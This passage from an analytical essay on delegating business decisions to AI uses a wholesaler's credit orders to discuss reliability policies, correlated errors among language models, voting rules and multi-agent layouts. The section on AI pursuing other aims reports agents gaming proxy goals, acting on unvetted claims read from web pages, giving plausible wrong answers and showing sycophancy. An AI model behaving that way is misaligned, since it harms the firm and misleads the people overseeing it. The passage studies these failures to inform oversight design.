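| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy works rather like insurance. It cut the portfolio's largest fall from about 35% to 12.5% with the fragile AI, but reduced annual growth by nearly three percentage points with the perfect AI.

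In a separate comparison, the policy beat five simpler rules in three of four settings. A rule that pulled every decision towards the older process did slightly better when the AI was persistently poor. But Dixon scored the rules on an objective much like the one his policy is designed to maximise, so its good result is unsurprising. On return relative to risk, the policy's average rank was no better than a plain confidence threshold's.

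The historical replay is more worrying. As Dixon restored the quality of the AI's evidence from degraded to original, the policy raised the AI's weight from 0.26 to 0.76. He counts this as a success because authority moved in the intended direction. But over the same range, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to volatility, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. The replay covers only one stretch of market history, so luck may explain some of this. Still, the policy gave the AI more authority as results worsened, so it isn't yet tracking the kind of performance a manager would care about.

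### Rare errors and changing conditions

Part of the difficulty is how the policy measures shaky beliefs. Dixon's "Belief-at-Risk" multiplies uncertainty about the current state by how fast beliefs are moving and by the expected loss. Suppose the loss is 10 in a downturn and 1 in normal trade, and beliefs are steady. A firm that thinks the two equally likely gets a score of 5.5. A firm that is 99% sure of a downturn gets about 0.8, because it is hardly uncertain. An AI that supplies probabilities close to 0 or 1 can therefore lower the measured risk of relying on it, even when those probabilities are wrong. Dixon prevents the AI's stated confidence from directly raising the AI's weight, but the same overconfidence can still enter through its probabilities.

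A record of past reliability should expose an AI that is often wrong, but it is much less useful for detecting one that makes rare, very expensive mistakes. If a program handles 1,000 orders without a disaster, the wholesaler can be about 95% sure that the true disaster rate is below three in a thousand, assuming that the orders are independent and conditions stay the same. If each disaster costs £50,000, a rate just under that would still cost about £150 an order on average, which may be more than the program saves.

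Some decisions leave no record of whether they were right. If the wholesaler refuses credit to a shop, it doesn't find out whether the shop would have paid. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, models a supervisor who oversees a machine in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. Because she concentrates on getting each case right, she may never learn whether the machine is better than she is. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* adds that a supervisor may therefore keep overriding a good machine without being prejudiced against machines. Investors have less of a problem, because they can see how a share performed whether or not they bought it. A wholesaler could get round the problem by following the AI on a small random sample of modest orders and accepting some bad debts.

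Even complete records go out of date. The wholesaler learns how a sixty-day credit decision turned out two months later, by which time the vendor may have replaced the model that made it. A sensible policy would reduce the AI's weight after any major update and restore it only as the updated AI proves reliable, although this would delay the benefit of a better model.

The fallback can also deteriorate. Dixon's older process stays as good when the AI is given more weight, but Athey and colleagues' employee does less as the AI improves. A firm that moves authority back to people after an AI failure may therefore find that they have not kept up their skills. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that lost expertise and sunk costs make delegation hard to reverse in public bodies. The wholesaler, similarly, could not quickly rebuild its credit department.

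### When the AI pursues something else

Athey and colleagues' main model assumes that the AI, when it succeeds, finds exactly what the firm wants. Their example of a human with other aims is a lorry driver who routes a delivery past a friend's town for lunch. An AI has no such personal aims, but it can still serve the firm's aims imperfectly, and in the illustration a small shortfall changes who should have priority. At E = 0.8, the employee should have priority if the AI's option is worth less than about 0.93 to the firm instead of 1. Below 0.96, the firm would already do better with no AI.

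*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies two ways a shortfall arises. First, the firm cannot write down everything it wants, so an AI agent told to resolve customer complaints quickly may close them unresolved. Similarly, a credit agent told to reduce late payments can easily do so by refusing every new shop. Second, the agent takes in information the firm never sees, such as a seller's web page, and may act on claims the firm would have rejected.

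The model also assumes that an AI that finds nothing reports nothing, so the firm can then turn to the employee's option. A language model may well offer a plausible wrong answer instead. If the firm could not tell wrong answers from right ones, the employee's option would never go ahead under AI priority, and she would have no reason to search. At E = 0.8, the firm would then expect 0.8 minus a fifth of the loss from a wrong answer, so any such loss would leave it worse off than with no AI.

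A firm can offer a human subordinate a bonus or threaten dismissal. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that to do the same with an AI agent, the firm would have to know what "motivates" it or assume that it responds to incentives as people do. The company that supplies the AI does respond to money, but buyers have trouble checking the work they receive. According to *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, human inspection of an AI provider's work is accurate but very expensive.

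Agents could avoid some misunderstandings by asking for clarification. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests training them to be uncertain about what their principal wants, so that they ask more often. Current systems may be inclined to comply instead. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that sycophancy and a bias towards following instructions can make an agent reluctant to challenge a request from a person or another AI agent.

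That leaves review and limits on what the agent may do. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, wider permission to act saves on review but lets more go wrong. The wholesaler can estimate the order value above which review is worthwhile. Suppose one order in a thousand is bad, a bad order loses its full value, and a review costs £20 and always catches a bad order. Review then pays for itself on orders above £20,000, and the agent can release smaller ones without it. If the true rate is three in a thousand, which a clean record of 1,000 orders could barely rule out, the limit should be about £6,700.

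## Combining several judgements into one

A wholesaler that worries about relying on one judge, human or machine, can ask several to assess the same order and combine their answers. This aggregation works well when the judges are reasonably accurate and make different mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, five combined answers may be little better than one.

### Why a group can beat its members

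In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how reliable a majority vote is. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the shop will pay. Each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one judge's error makes another's no more or less likely. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

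where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. If there are five judges and each is right 80% of the time, all five are right in 32.8% of cases, exactly four in 41.0% and exactly three in 20.5%. The majority is therefore right about 94% of the time.

Condorcet's jury theorem states that adding more judges like these brings the majority's chance of being right ever closer to 100%, provided that p is above one half. When p is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. For example, five judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right only 32% of the time. If a new kind of fraud fools most of the wholesaler's judges, the wholesaler would do better to ask one of them than to hold a vote.

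Credit limits are amounts, so the firm would average them instead of counting votes. If five judges make independent errors of the same typical size and aren't biased high or low, the typical error of their average is 1/√5, or about 45%, of one judge's.

### When judges share mistakes

Both results depend on independence. Correlated errors are mistakes that several judges tend to make on the same cases, so they don't cancel out. The error correlation, ρ, is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. When n judges are about equally accurate and every pair has the same ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. So they carry as much information as a smaller number of independent judges:

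effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

When the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) is 0.6, five judges count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.7.

The effective number describes how much an average varies. It is a much less reliable guide to how often a majority vote will be right, because two panels with the same effective number can vote very differently. Here are two invented panels of three judges, each deciding 100 cases.

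| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrong | 70 | 60 |
| Exactly one judge wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly two judges wrong | 30 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 10 |
| Majority right | 70 | 90 |

In both panels, every judge is right on 80 cases and every pair of judges shares 10 mistakes, so ρ is 0.375 and the effective number of judges is 1.7. Yet voting makes Panel A less accurate than any of its judges and Panel B more accurate.

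A better rule could achieve more with Panel A, because at least one of its members is always right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that the accuracy of any method that picks one member's answer cannot exceed the share of cases in which at least one member is right. That limit is 100% for Panel A and 90% for Panel B. Reaching it would require knowing which member to believe in each case, which is usually the hard part.

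### How alike language models' mistakes are

An organisation that buys models from different companies may still not get independent opinions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

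This 60% leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, so it isn't a value of ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ directly for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models classified pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

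Some of these mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and those people often disagreed. But where at least 80% of them agreed, the effective number rose only to about 2.7. Excluding one method with erratic results, cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independence on any of the four datasets he tried.

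Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses to a prompt was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Small open-weight models, which anyone can download, made quite different mistakes from the leading ones. A panel of six leading and five small models counted as 3.8 independent judges.

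The larger, mixed panel was still less accurate than the three leading models alone. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for theirs, because the small models made different mistakes but also far more of them. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel did better than they did, by 71.3% to 68.0%. So a firm shouldn't add a weak judge merely because it makes different mistakes.

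The company that made a model is also a poor guide to which models differ. Kohli's three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another model family shared just as many errors with the existing judge as one from the same family. Pairing a model that was reluctant to commit itself with a decisive one produced a more useful difference. Adding a second stage gained 10.0 percentage points for the arrangement whose errors least resembled the judge's, and 3.0 for the one whose errors most resembled them. The experiment covered only six arrangements, so this is suggestive at best.

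Averaging numerical estimates has the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines back-of-the-envelope estimates. If the models' errors had been independent, averaging across models would have reduced their bias by a factor of between 2.8 and 3.9. The actual factor was between 1.0 (no improvement) and 1.65, because the models erred in the same direction on the same items. A faulty answer key could also create this pattern, but removing the suspect items changed the average error per item by only about 5%.

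The wholesaler can measure correlation for itself by running each candidate model on past orders. Kohli's estimate stabilised after about 200 cases. Testing on past orders would not, however, detect mistakes the models share about shops the wholesaler refused.

Correlation also matters between organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about a fifth of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the difference is unfair. But an applicant whom one model misjudges is less likely to be judged correctly by another firm than the number of firms suggests.

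### Choosing which mistake to make

The wholesaler can go wrong by refusing a shop that would have paid or by supplying one that fails. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) showed in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that an organisation's structure affects which of these errors it is more likely to make. In a hierarchy every reviewer must approve a proposal, while in what they call a polyarchy one approval is enough.

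Suppose that two independent screeners each accept 80% of good shops and 30% of bad ones.

| Rule | Good shops accepted | Bad shops accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One screener decides | 80% | 30% |
| Both must accept | 64% | 9% |
| Either may accept | 96% | 51% |

To choose a rule, the wholesaler needs to know what each error costs and how common bad shops are. Say a good order earns £5,000 and a bad one loses £50,000. If 5 shops in 100 are bad, letting either screener accept earns £328,500 per 100 applications, and requiring both to accept earns £281,500. If 10 in 100 are bad, letting either accept earns £177,000 and requiring both earns £243,000. Requiring both becomes the better rule when about 7 shops in 100 are bad, even though the screeners are just as accurate.

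A single screener's result lies halfway between the other two, so using one screener is never the best choice unless the second costs too much. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) includes that cost and works out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree. In an earlier version of their 1986 paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) thought the conditions favouring polyarchies were more plausible. That seems doubtful for trade credit, where one failure can wipe out the profit on ten good orders, unless bad shops are rare.

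Shared errors weaken both rules. If the two screeners' errors have a correlation of 0.6, requiring both to accept a shop lets in 22% of bad shops instead of 9%, and requiring only one to accept it lets in 86% of good shops instead of 96%. A second signature from a similar model may therefore look like a strict control but stop only about a quarter of the bad orders that a single screener would let through.

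Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extended this analysis to committees in which any chosen number of members must approve. They measure a rule's loss as

(share of good cases rejected) + κ × (share of bad cases accepted),

where κ is the odds that a case is bad, multiplied by how many times worse it is to accept a bad case than to reject a good one. In the wholesaler's example, κ is about 0.5 with 5 bad shops in 100 and 1.1 with 10. A higher κ calls for more approvals.

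They then collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, such as checking code and verifying facts. They set the number of required approvals using half of the items and tested it on the other half. Simple majority voting gave a loss of 60.25 (losses are multiplied by 100). Choosing the number of approvals according to how bad each kind of error was, while treating errors as independent, cut the loss to 52.50. Accounting for the measured correlations cut it further, to 50.77. Over four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from the first change, which requires a firm to estimate how often each model approves good and bad cases, but not how far the models' errors are correlated.

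Asking one model the same question three times and taking the majority answer helped very little in Li and Hai's data, because the repeated answers nearly always contained the same errors. Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote when judges' errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones. For example, honest accounts might leave one reviewer in five with a small doubt, while a well-forged set might satisfy every reviewer.

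### Votes that contradict each other

When a decision rests on several questions, as it often does, a group can contradict itself even if none of its members does. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem. Suppose the wholesaler grants credit only if the shop is solvent and the order is genuine, and three reviewers vote as follows.

| | Is the shop solvent? | Is the order genuine? | Grant credit? |
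|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer applies the rule correctly, but different majorities find that the shop is solvent, that the order is genuine, and that the wholesaler should refuse credit. If the shopkeeper asks why, the wholesaler can't give a reason that most reviewers agree with.

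The firm can avoid the contradiction by counting votes only on the two questions and applying its rule to the results, or by counting votes only on the credit decision. Whoever chooses the method has some real authority over the outcome, since in this case the firm would grant the credit under one method and refuse it under the other.

The choice also affects accuracy. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time on each question, and all mistakes are independent. When the shop is solvent and the order genuine, voting on the questions grants credit 80% of the time, while voting on the decision grants it only 70% of the time. When the shop is solvent but the order is fake, voting on the questions wrongly grants credit about 9% of the time, compared with about 7% for voting on the decision. Voting on the questions is the more permissive method, and the wholesaler can choose between the two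 much as it chose between requiring one signature and two. Another advantage of voting on the questions is that the reasons it produces match the decision.

List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee consistent answers for every possible set of votes if it treats all reviewers alike and handles every question in the same way. The usual way around this is to treat the questions differently, deriving the answers to some from the answers to others.

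Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, takes Arrow's theorem, another impossibility result, to mean that no optimal way of combining AI agents' answers exists. The theorem shows that no method of combining people's rankings of several options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Tillmann's reading seems to stretch the theorem too far, because Arrow was concerned with preferences, where there may be no right answer. There is a right answer to whether a shop is solvent, so the wholesaler can compare voting rules by how often they produce it.

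### Combining people with machines

Studies of people working with AI appear to conflict. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies found that human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone, although they showed gains in creating content (reported in Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026, *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*). But Zöller and colleagues (2025) found that mixed groups of doctors and language models diagnosed written clinical cases better than groups of only doctors or only models.

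Part of the explanation is that studies compare the combination with different baselines. Suppose a credit manager is right on 80 orders out of 100, a model is right on 90, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 72 orders and both are wrong on 2, so they disagree on 26. If the manager settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair gets 85 right, which equals the average of their separate scores. A researcher could truthfully report this as a success compared with the manager alone, or as a failure compared with the model alone.

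To beat the model, the manager has to pick the right answer in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements, which is hard for someone who is less accurate than the model overall. She is more likely to succeed if she can tell which cases she knows more about than the model does. The loan officers whom Chen and colleagues studied, for example, added value when they used information that the model lacked.

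The mistakes that two decision-makers share limit how well they can do as a pair. In this example, the manager and the model share two mistakes, so always choosing the right answer when they disagreed would get 98 orders right. If they shared eight mistakes, the most they could get right would be 92, and the manager would have to choose correctly in more than 12 of 14 disagreements to beat the model. According to Zöller and colleagues, their mixed groups did well because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes.

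The weight each judge gets also matters. For independent judges answering a yes-or-no question, the best weight is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability of being right. This is about 1.4 for the manager and 2.2 for the model, so adding one manager's vote to the model's never changes the result. Two such managers have a combined weight of 2.8 and can outvote the model when they agree. The three together are right 92.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the model alone. A group may therefore gain from a vote when a pair cannot, which could be another reason for the difference between the two findings. Equal weights would give the same result here, but if the model were right 95% of the time, the best rule would be to ignore both managers.

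The squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the judges' squared errors, but it can easily be larger than the best judge's. If the manager proposes a limit of £50,000, the model's output is £10,000 and the right limit is £25,000, their average of £30,000 is closer than either. If the right limit is £10,000, the model is correct and the average is £20,000 too high.

More recent trials in companies provide limited evidence on this. Farach and colleagues cite a 2025 field experiment at Procter & Gamble, a consumer-goods firm, in which teams working with AI performed best. In their own experiment, 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap worked in pairs to write a one-page plan. Half of the pairs used Microsoft's AI assistant however they liked. The other half had to discuss the plan on a video call and then have the assistant write a draft from the transcript. The pairs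 who had to follow this procedure produced fewer and worse documents.

Since everyone had the assistant, the experiment cannot show whether people and AI do better together than apart. It also doesn't test the procedure reliably, because one group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, and few people in the second group followed the procedure. Of the 165 whom the researchers could classify, 77 were unable to meet their partner online and only 37 used the assistant jointly as intended. The result does illustrate that people have to find each other before they can combine their judgements, a requirement the voting formulas leave out.

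### Voting or discussing until agreement

Language models can exchange arguments in seconds, so a firm could have them discuss an order instead of just voting on it. In a consensus protocol, the models revise their answers until none of them disagrees with the result. In some other systems, one model acts as a judge, reads the proposals and picks one. A discussion can correct a mistake that a vote count would have preserved, because one participant may point out a fact that the others missed. But it also makes the final votes less independent, since each participant has seen the others' answers.

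*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compared these methods using Meta's Llama 3 models. Consensus did better on questions that depended mainly on knowledge, while voting and judging did better on those that depended on logic. Longer discussions hurt performance, but having each agent write its own solution first helped. The Llama 3 models are now old, so the methods may rank differently with current models.

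Much of the gain from discussion goes to weak participants, so the result can be far better than the average participant but only slightly better than the best. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports models' accuracy before and after they exchanged answers. On a test of general knowledge, a small Llama model rose from 43% to 79%, while the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 rose from 62% to 63%. On competition mathematics, the small model rose from 3% to 54% and DeepSeek-R1 from 70% to 72%.

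*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with four stronger models, which could propose answers or vote until a majority formed. On graduate-level science questions, the group scored 87.4% and its best member 85.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. On a test of reasoning about stories, the group scored slightly below its best member. For 95.5% of the science questions, at least one of the four models had the right answer. In one case, the group answered that a telescope could detect three of the listed stars, as three of the models had said, even though the fourth had noticed that one of those stars was so bright that it would overwhelm the detector.

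On simpler judgements, discussion may reduce accuracy. In *SLMJury* (2026), small language models judged whether answers were correct. The best panel of three scored 89.61% by majority vote, against 89.55% for the best single model, and no group that debated scored higher than its strongest member.

These comparisons are a little unfair to groups, because a firm often doesn't know which model is best. No single model led on all three of Tian and colleagues' tests, and the one that led on science came 21 points behind the leader at following instructions. The group was at or near the top on all three. A firm with no record of past outcomes might reasonably pay for several models as insurance against choosing badly. Once it has a record, it should check whether the best model alone would be enough, because a group can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know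 Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%.

If the firm lets its models confer, small details of the procedure can affect the result. When Tian and colleagues let models see the votes already cast, the answer that received the first vote won 68% of the time, up from 54%. Showing which model had written each answer raised the share of ties from 14% to 23%, as models voted more often for their own answers. Hiding the models' names and the running totals is an easy precaution.

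The firm also has to decide when the discussion is over. Ruan and colleagues give an example in which two of three models answer 17 to a mathematics problem and the third answers 13, which is correct. A system that stopped at the first majority would return 17, but one round later, after the models have read each other's reasoning, the majority answers 13. Ruan and colleagues propose stopping only when agreement has lasted for a set number of rounds, without waiting for the slowest model in each round. This cut the average delay by a factor of 1.2 to 20 and kept accuracy within 2.5% of other methods.

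Lasting agreement can still be wrong, and after a discussion it is hard to tell how much evidence supports it. The wholesaler can keep some of that information by collecting each model's answer before it sees the others' and storing these first answers with the final one. If five models end up approving the £50,000 order, the credit manager can check whether all five approved it at the start or four switched to approval after reading the fifth's answer.

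## Dividing one decision among many agents

When several models vote on an order, they all answer the same question. A firm can instead give each agent a different part of the question, as it divides work among employees. This can save time, but no agent sees all the evidence, so the result depends on what information the agents pass to each other.

### From the order to the warehouse

Suppose a coordinating agent receives the shop's £50,000 order. It first splits the task into questions: whether the shop pays its suppliers on time, whether it has enough cash, whether the order is genuine, and what terms to offer. If the agent leaves a question out, that question may go unanswered. For example, no agent will look into the lease unless the coordinating agent asks about the shop's premises.

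It then assigns the parts. Three agents can work on the first three questions at the same time, but the agent that sets the terms has to wait for their answers. If each part takes four minutes, the team needs eight minutes plus the time it spends on messages, compared with sixteen minutes for one agent working alone.

The agents pass on summaries because sending everything they had read would defeat the purpose of dividing the work. Say the payments agent looks at the shop's last twelve payments. Nine were on time, and the last three were 5, 12 and 19 days late. It reports that the shop pays three days late on average. This is true, but it leaves out that the shop is getting slower each time, perhaps because it is running out of cash. A single agent doing the whole job would still have had all twelve payments when it set the terms.

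Next, the coordinating agent checks the reports. It can notice that one is missing or that two disagree, but it cannot tell from an average that the delays are growing. To find that out, it would have to open the payment records itself, and doing this for every report would repeat most of the work it had just handed out.

When the system assembles the answer, parts that are each correct may not fit together. For example, the risk agent may have estimated the chance of default on thirty-day terms, while the terms agent offers sixty days. The system then sends the warehouse a release instruction, which contains an amount and a code but none of the doubts the agents raised.

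### Four ways to connect the agents

The wholesaler doesn't have to route everything through a coordinating agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, most of them with three working agents. Its first author, Yubin Kim, is not the Kim who led the study of correlated errors. The last column gives the average number of turns per task, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response.

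| Layout | How it works | Information it can lose | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | One agent does everything | Early details, if the record grows too long | 7.2 |
| Independent agents | Each works alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them | Links and contradictions between findings | 11.4 |
| Coordinating agent | Workers report to one agent and not to each other | Whatever the reports omit or the coordinating agent fails to pass on | 27.7 |
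| Peers in contact | All the agents exchange messages and try to agree | Whatever the messages omit, and findings that one agent gives up for the sake of agreement | 26.1 |
| Mixture | A coordinating agent, with some direct contact between workers | Things that workers settle between themselves, and which version is current | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues measured how often agents failed to use a fact that they had already established. The rate was 15.8–25.2% for single agents and 24.1% for independent agents, but only 11.2% for peers and 8.3% for teams with a coordinating agent. A single agent has the whole history in front of it, but evidently doesn't always use it, and a second agent can point out what the first one forgot.

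Agents in the mixture misread messages, clashed over who was doing what, or worked from different versions of the facts at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 3.2% for peers and 1.8% with a coordinating agent. At the wholesaler, for example, the risk and terms agents might agree directly on £20,000 while the coordinating agent is still working with £30,000.

### When dividing the work helps

A team of agents usually does more computing than one agent, so it may do better simply because it tries harder. To separate the two effects, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure called collaboration gain:

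Γ = team's performance / best performance of one agent with the same resources.

Dividing the work helps only if Γ is above 1.

Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations to make this kind of comparison, each combining a model, a layout and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, and kept the instructions, tools and computing budgets the same for every layout. The table shows how often a single agent and a team with a coordinating agent succeeded, averaged across models.

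| Benchmark | Kind of task | One agent | Coordinated team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial research | 35% | 63% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 32% | 32% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office work such as email and scheduling | 63% | 62% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 52% | 51% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Administering computer systems | 34% | 28% | −19.2% |
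| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50.3% |

Peers did somewhat better than a single agent at finding facts (+9.2%) and office work (+5.6%). Independent agents had the worst result, succeeding at only 17% of the Minecraft tasks, 70.0% below the single agent's rate. Γ therefore ranged from about 1.8 for the coordinated team in finance to 0.3 for independent agents in Minecraft. Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%. The software and computer-systems results come from only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences there mean little.

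The agents' logs help to explain the two extremes. On a question about a merger, a single agent searched one source after another and didn't get far into any of them. In the team, one agent covered news and regulation, another the company's official filings, and a third the effect on operations. None of them needed the others' results to start. To make a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and makes the wall. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the materials, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything useful.

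The shop's order has features of both. Agents can check the shop's payments, cash and identity separately, but the credit limit, the payment date and any deposit depend on each other. The wholesaler should probably divide the fact-finding among several agents and let one agent with access to the original records set all the terms.

The budgets in this experiment may not have been as equal as Kim and colleagues intended. A single agent could take at most ten steps on a task, while the three workers under a coordinating agent could take up to 45 between them. The coordinated team succeeded about as often as the single agent overall but had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so it must have used about three times as many tokens. The teams' failures are more convincing if they had extra computing, but part of the gain in finance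 may come from doing more work rather than from dividing it.

### How much worse errors get

According to Kim and colleagues, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while a coordinating agent that checked the work kept this to 4.4 times. The figure was 7.8 for peers and 5.1 for the mixture. A single agent already failed at 43% of the Minecraft tasks, so the 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as one agent.

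The figures estimate, from the tokens in the agents' logs, how much extra work results when agents fail to coordinate. Measured by failed tasks, the increase was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The larger figures also didn't predict success by themselves once Kim and colleagues allowed for other differences between the layouts. The order of the layouts is still believable, since independent agents have nobody to catch their mistakes. But a firm that adds a checking agent should not expect three-quarters fewer failures.

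### Predicting which layout will work

Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. This comes from an equation they fitted to all 260 results. Leaving out some smaller terms, the benefit of adding agents in that equation is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

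The 45% threshold is much less exact than it looks. It depends on the estimate of 0.040, whose 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even the sign is uncertain. The study also used only six benchmarks, and when Kim and colleagues allowed for the similarity of results within each benchmark, the term for falling returns was no longer statistically significant. They call falling returns their most robust finding, but the term that remained significant shows only that teams tend to do well on the same tasks as a single agent. Peers also beat the single agent at office work, where it already succeeded 63% of the time, well above the threshold. The threshold is a good reason to try one agent first, but not to rule out a team without testing it.

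The equation explained about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations that Kim and colleagues had held back from the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). Yet it picked the best of the five layouts for 87% of held-back configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Both can be true because picking a layout requires only ranking the options correctly. Suppose the equation predicts that one agent will succeed 60% of the time and a team 40%, and the true rates are 35% and 20%. Both predictions are far off, but the firm still picks the better layout. It also helped that the held-back configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. If nearly every model does best with a coordinated team in finance and alone in Minecraft, an equation can pick layouts well by capturing that pattern. The equation did poorly when Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark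 and tried to predict its success rates.

Most of the fuller equation's explanatory power had little to do with coordination. A simpler equation that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents had an R² of 0.360. A wholesaler with a new kind of decision would learn more from testing one agent and two or three teams of agents on a hundred past orders than from either equation.

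### What newer models change

Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on the 100 web-research tasks. For each one, the equation wrongly predicted that the mixture would be the best layout.

| Model | One agent | Coordinating agent | Peers | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
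| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

Teams still helped with better models. The best team beat a single agent by 39% and 41% in relative terms with the two Gemini models, far more than the average gain with the older models. The gain was only 7% with GPT-5.2, which did best alone. This fits the idea that teams help less when a single agent is already good, but three models on one benchmark are weak evidence, and picking the best of several teams after the fact exaggerates the gain. Contrary to the earlier results, even independent agents beat a single agent with the Gemini models.

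Developers have released much stronger models since then. A model that can use all of a long file has less need of helpers, but it may also write better summaries and clearer instructions, which would make helpers more useful. A firm should therefore repeat its comparison after a major upgrade.

The number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues used the averages for each layout to estimate the number of turns as 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents. This gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, although the largest team they tried had nine. In a separate test, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more.

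A firm that can afford only some strong models may do better to use them as workers. In all three model families, a weak coordinating agent with strong workers beat a strong coordinating agent with weak workers by two to five percentage points. These gaps are small for a test of 100 tasks, but they make sense if the coordinating agent can do little with a poor report. Coordinated teams of mixed ability scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model.

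### Why divided work fails

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 14 kinds of failure in teams of agents. People who labelled the same cases agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). According to Kim and colleagues, the catalogue has three groups.

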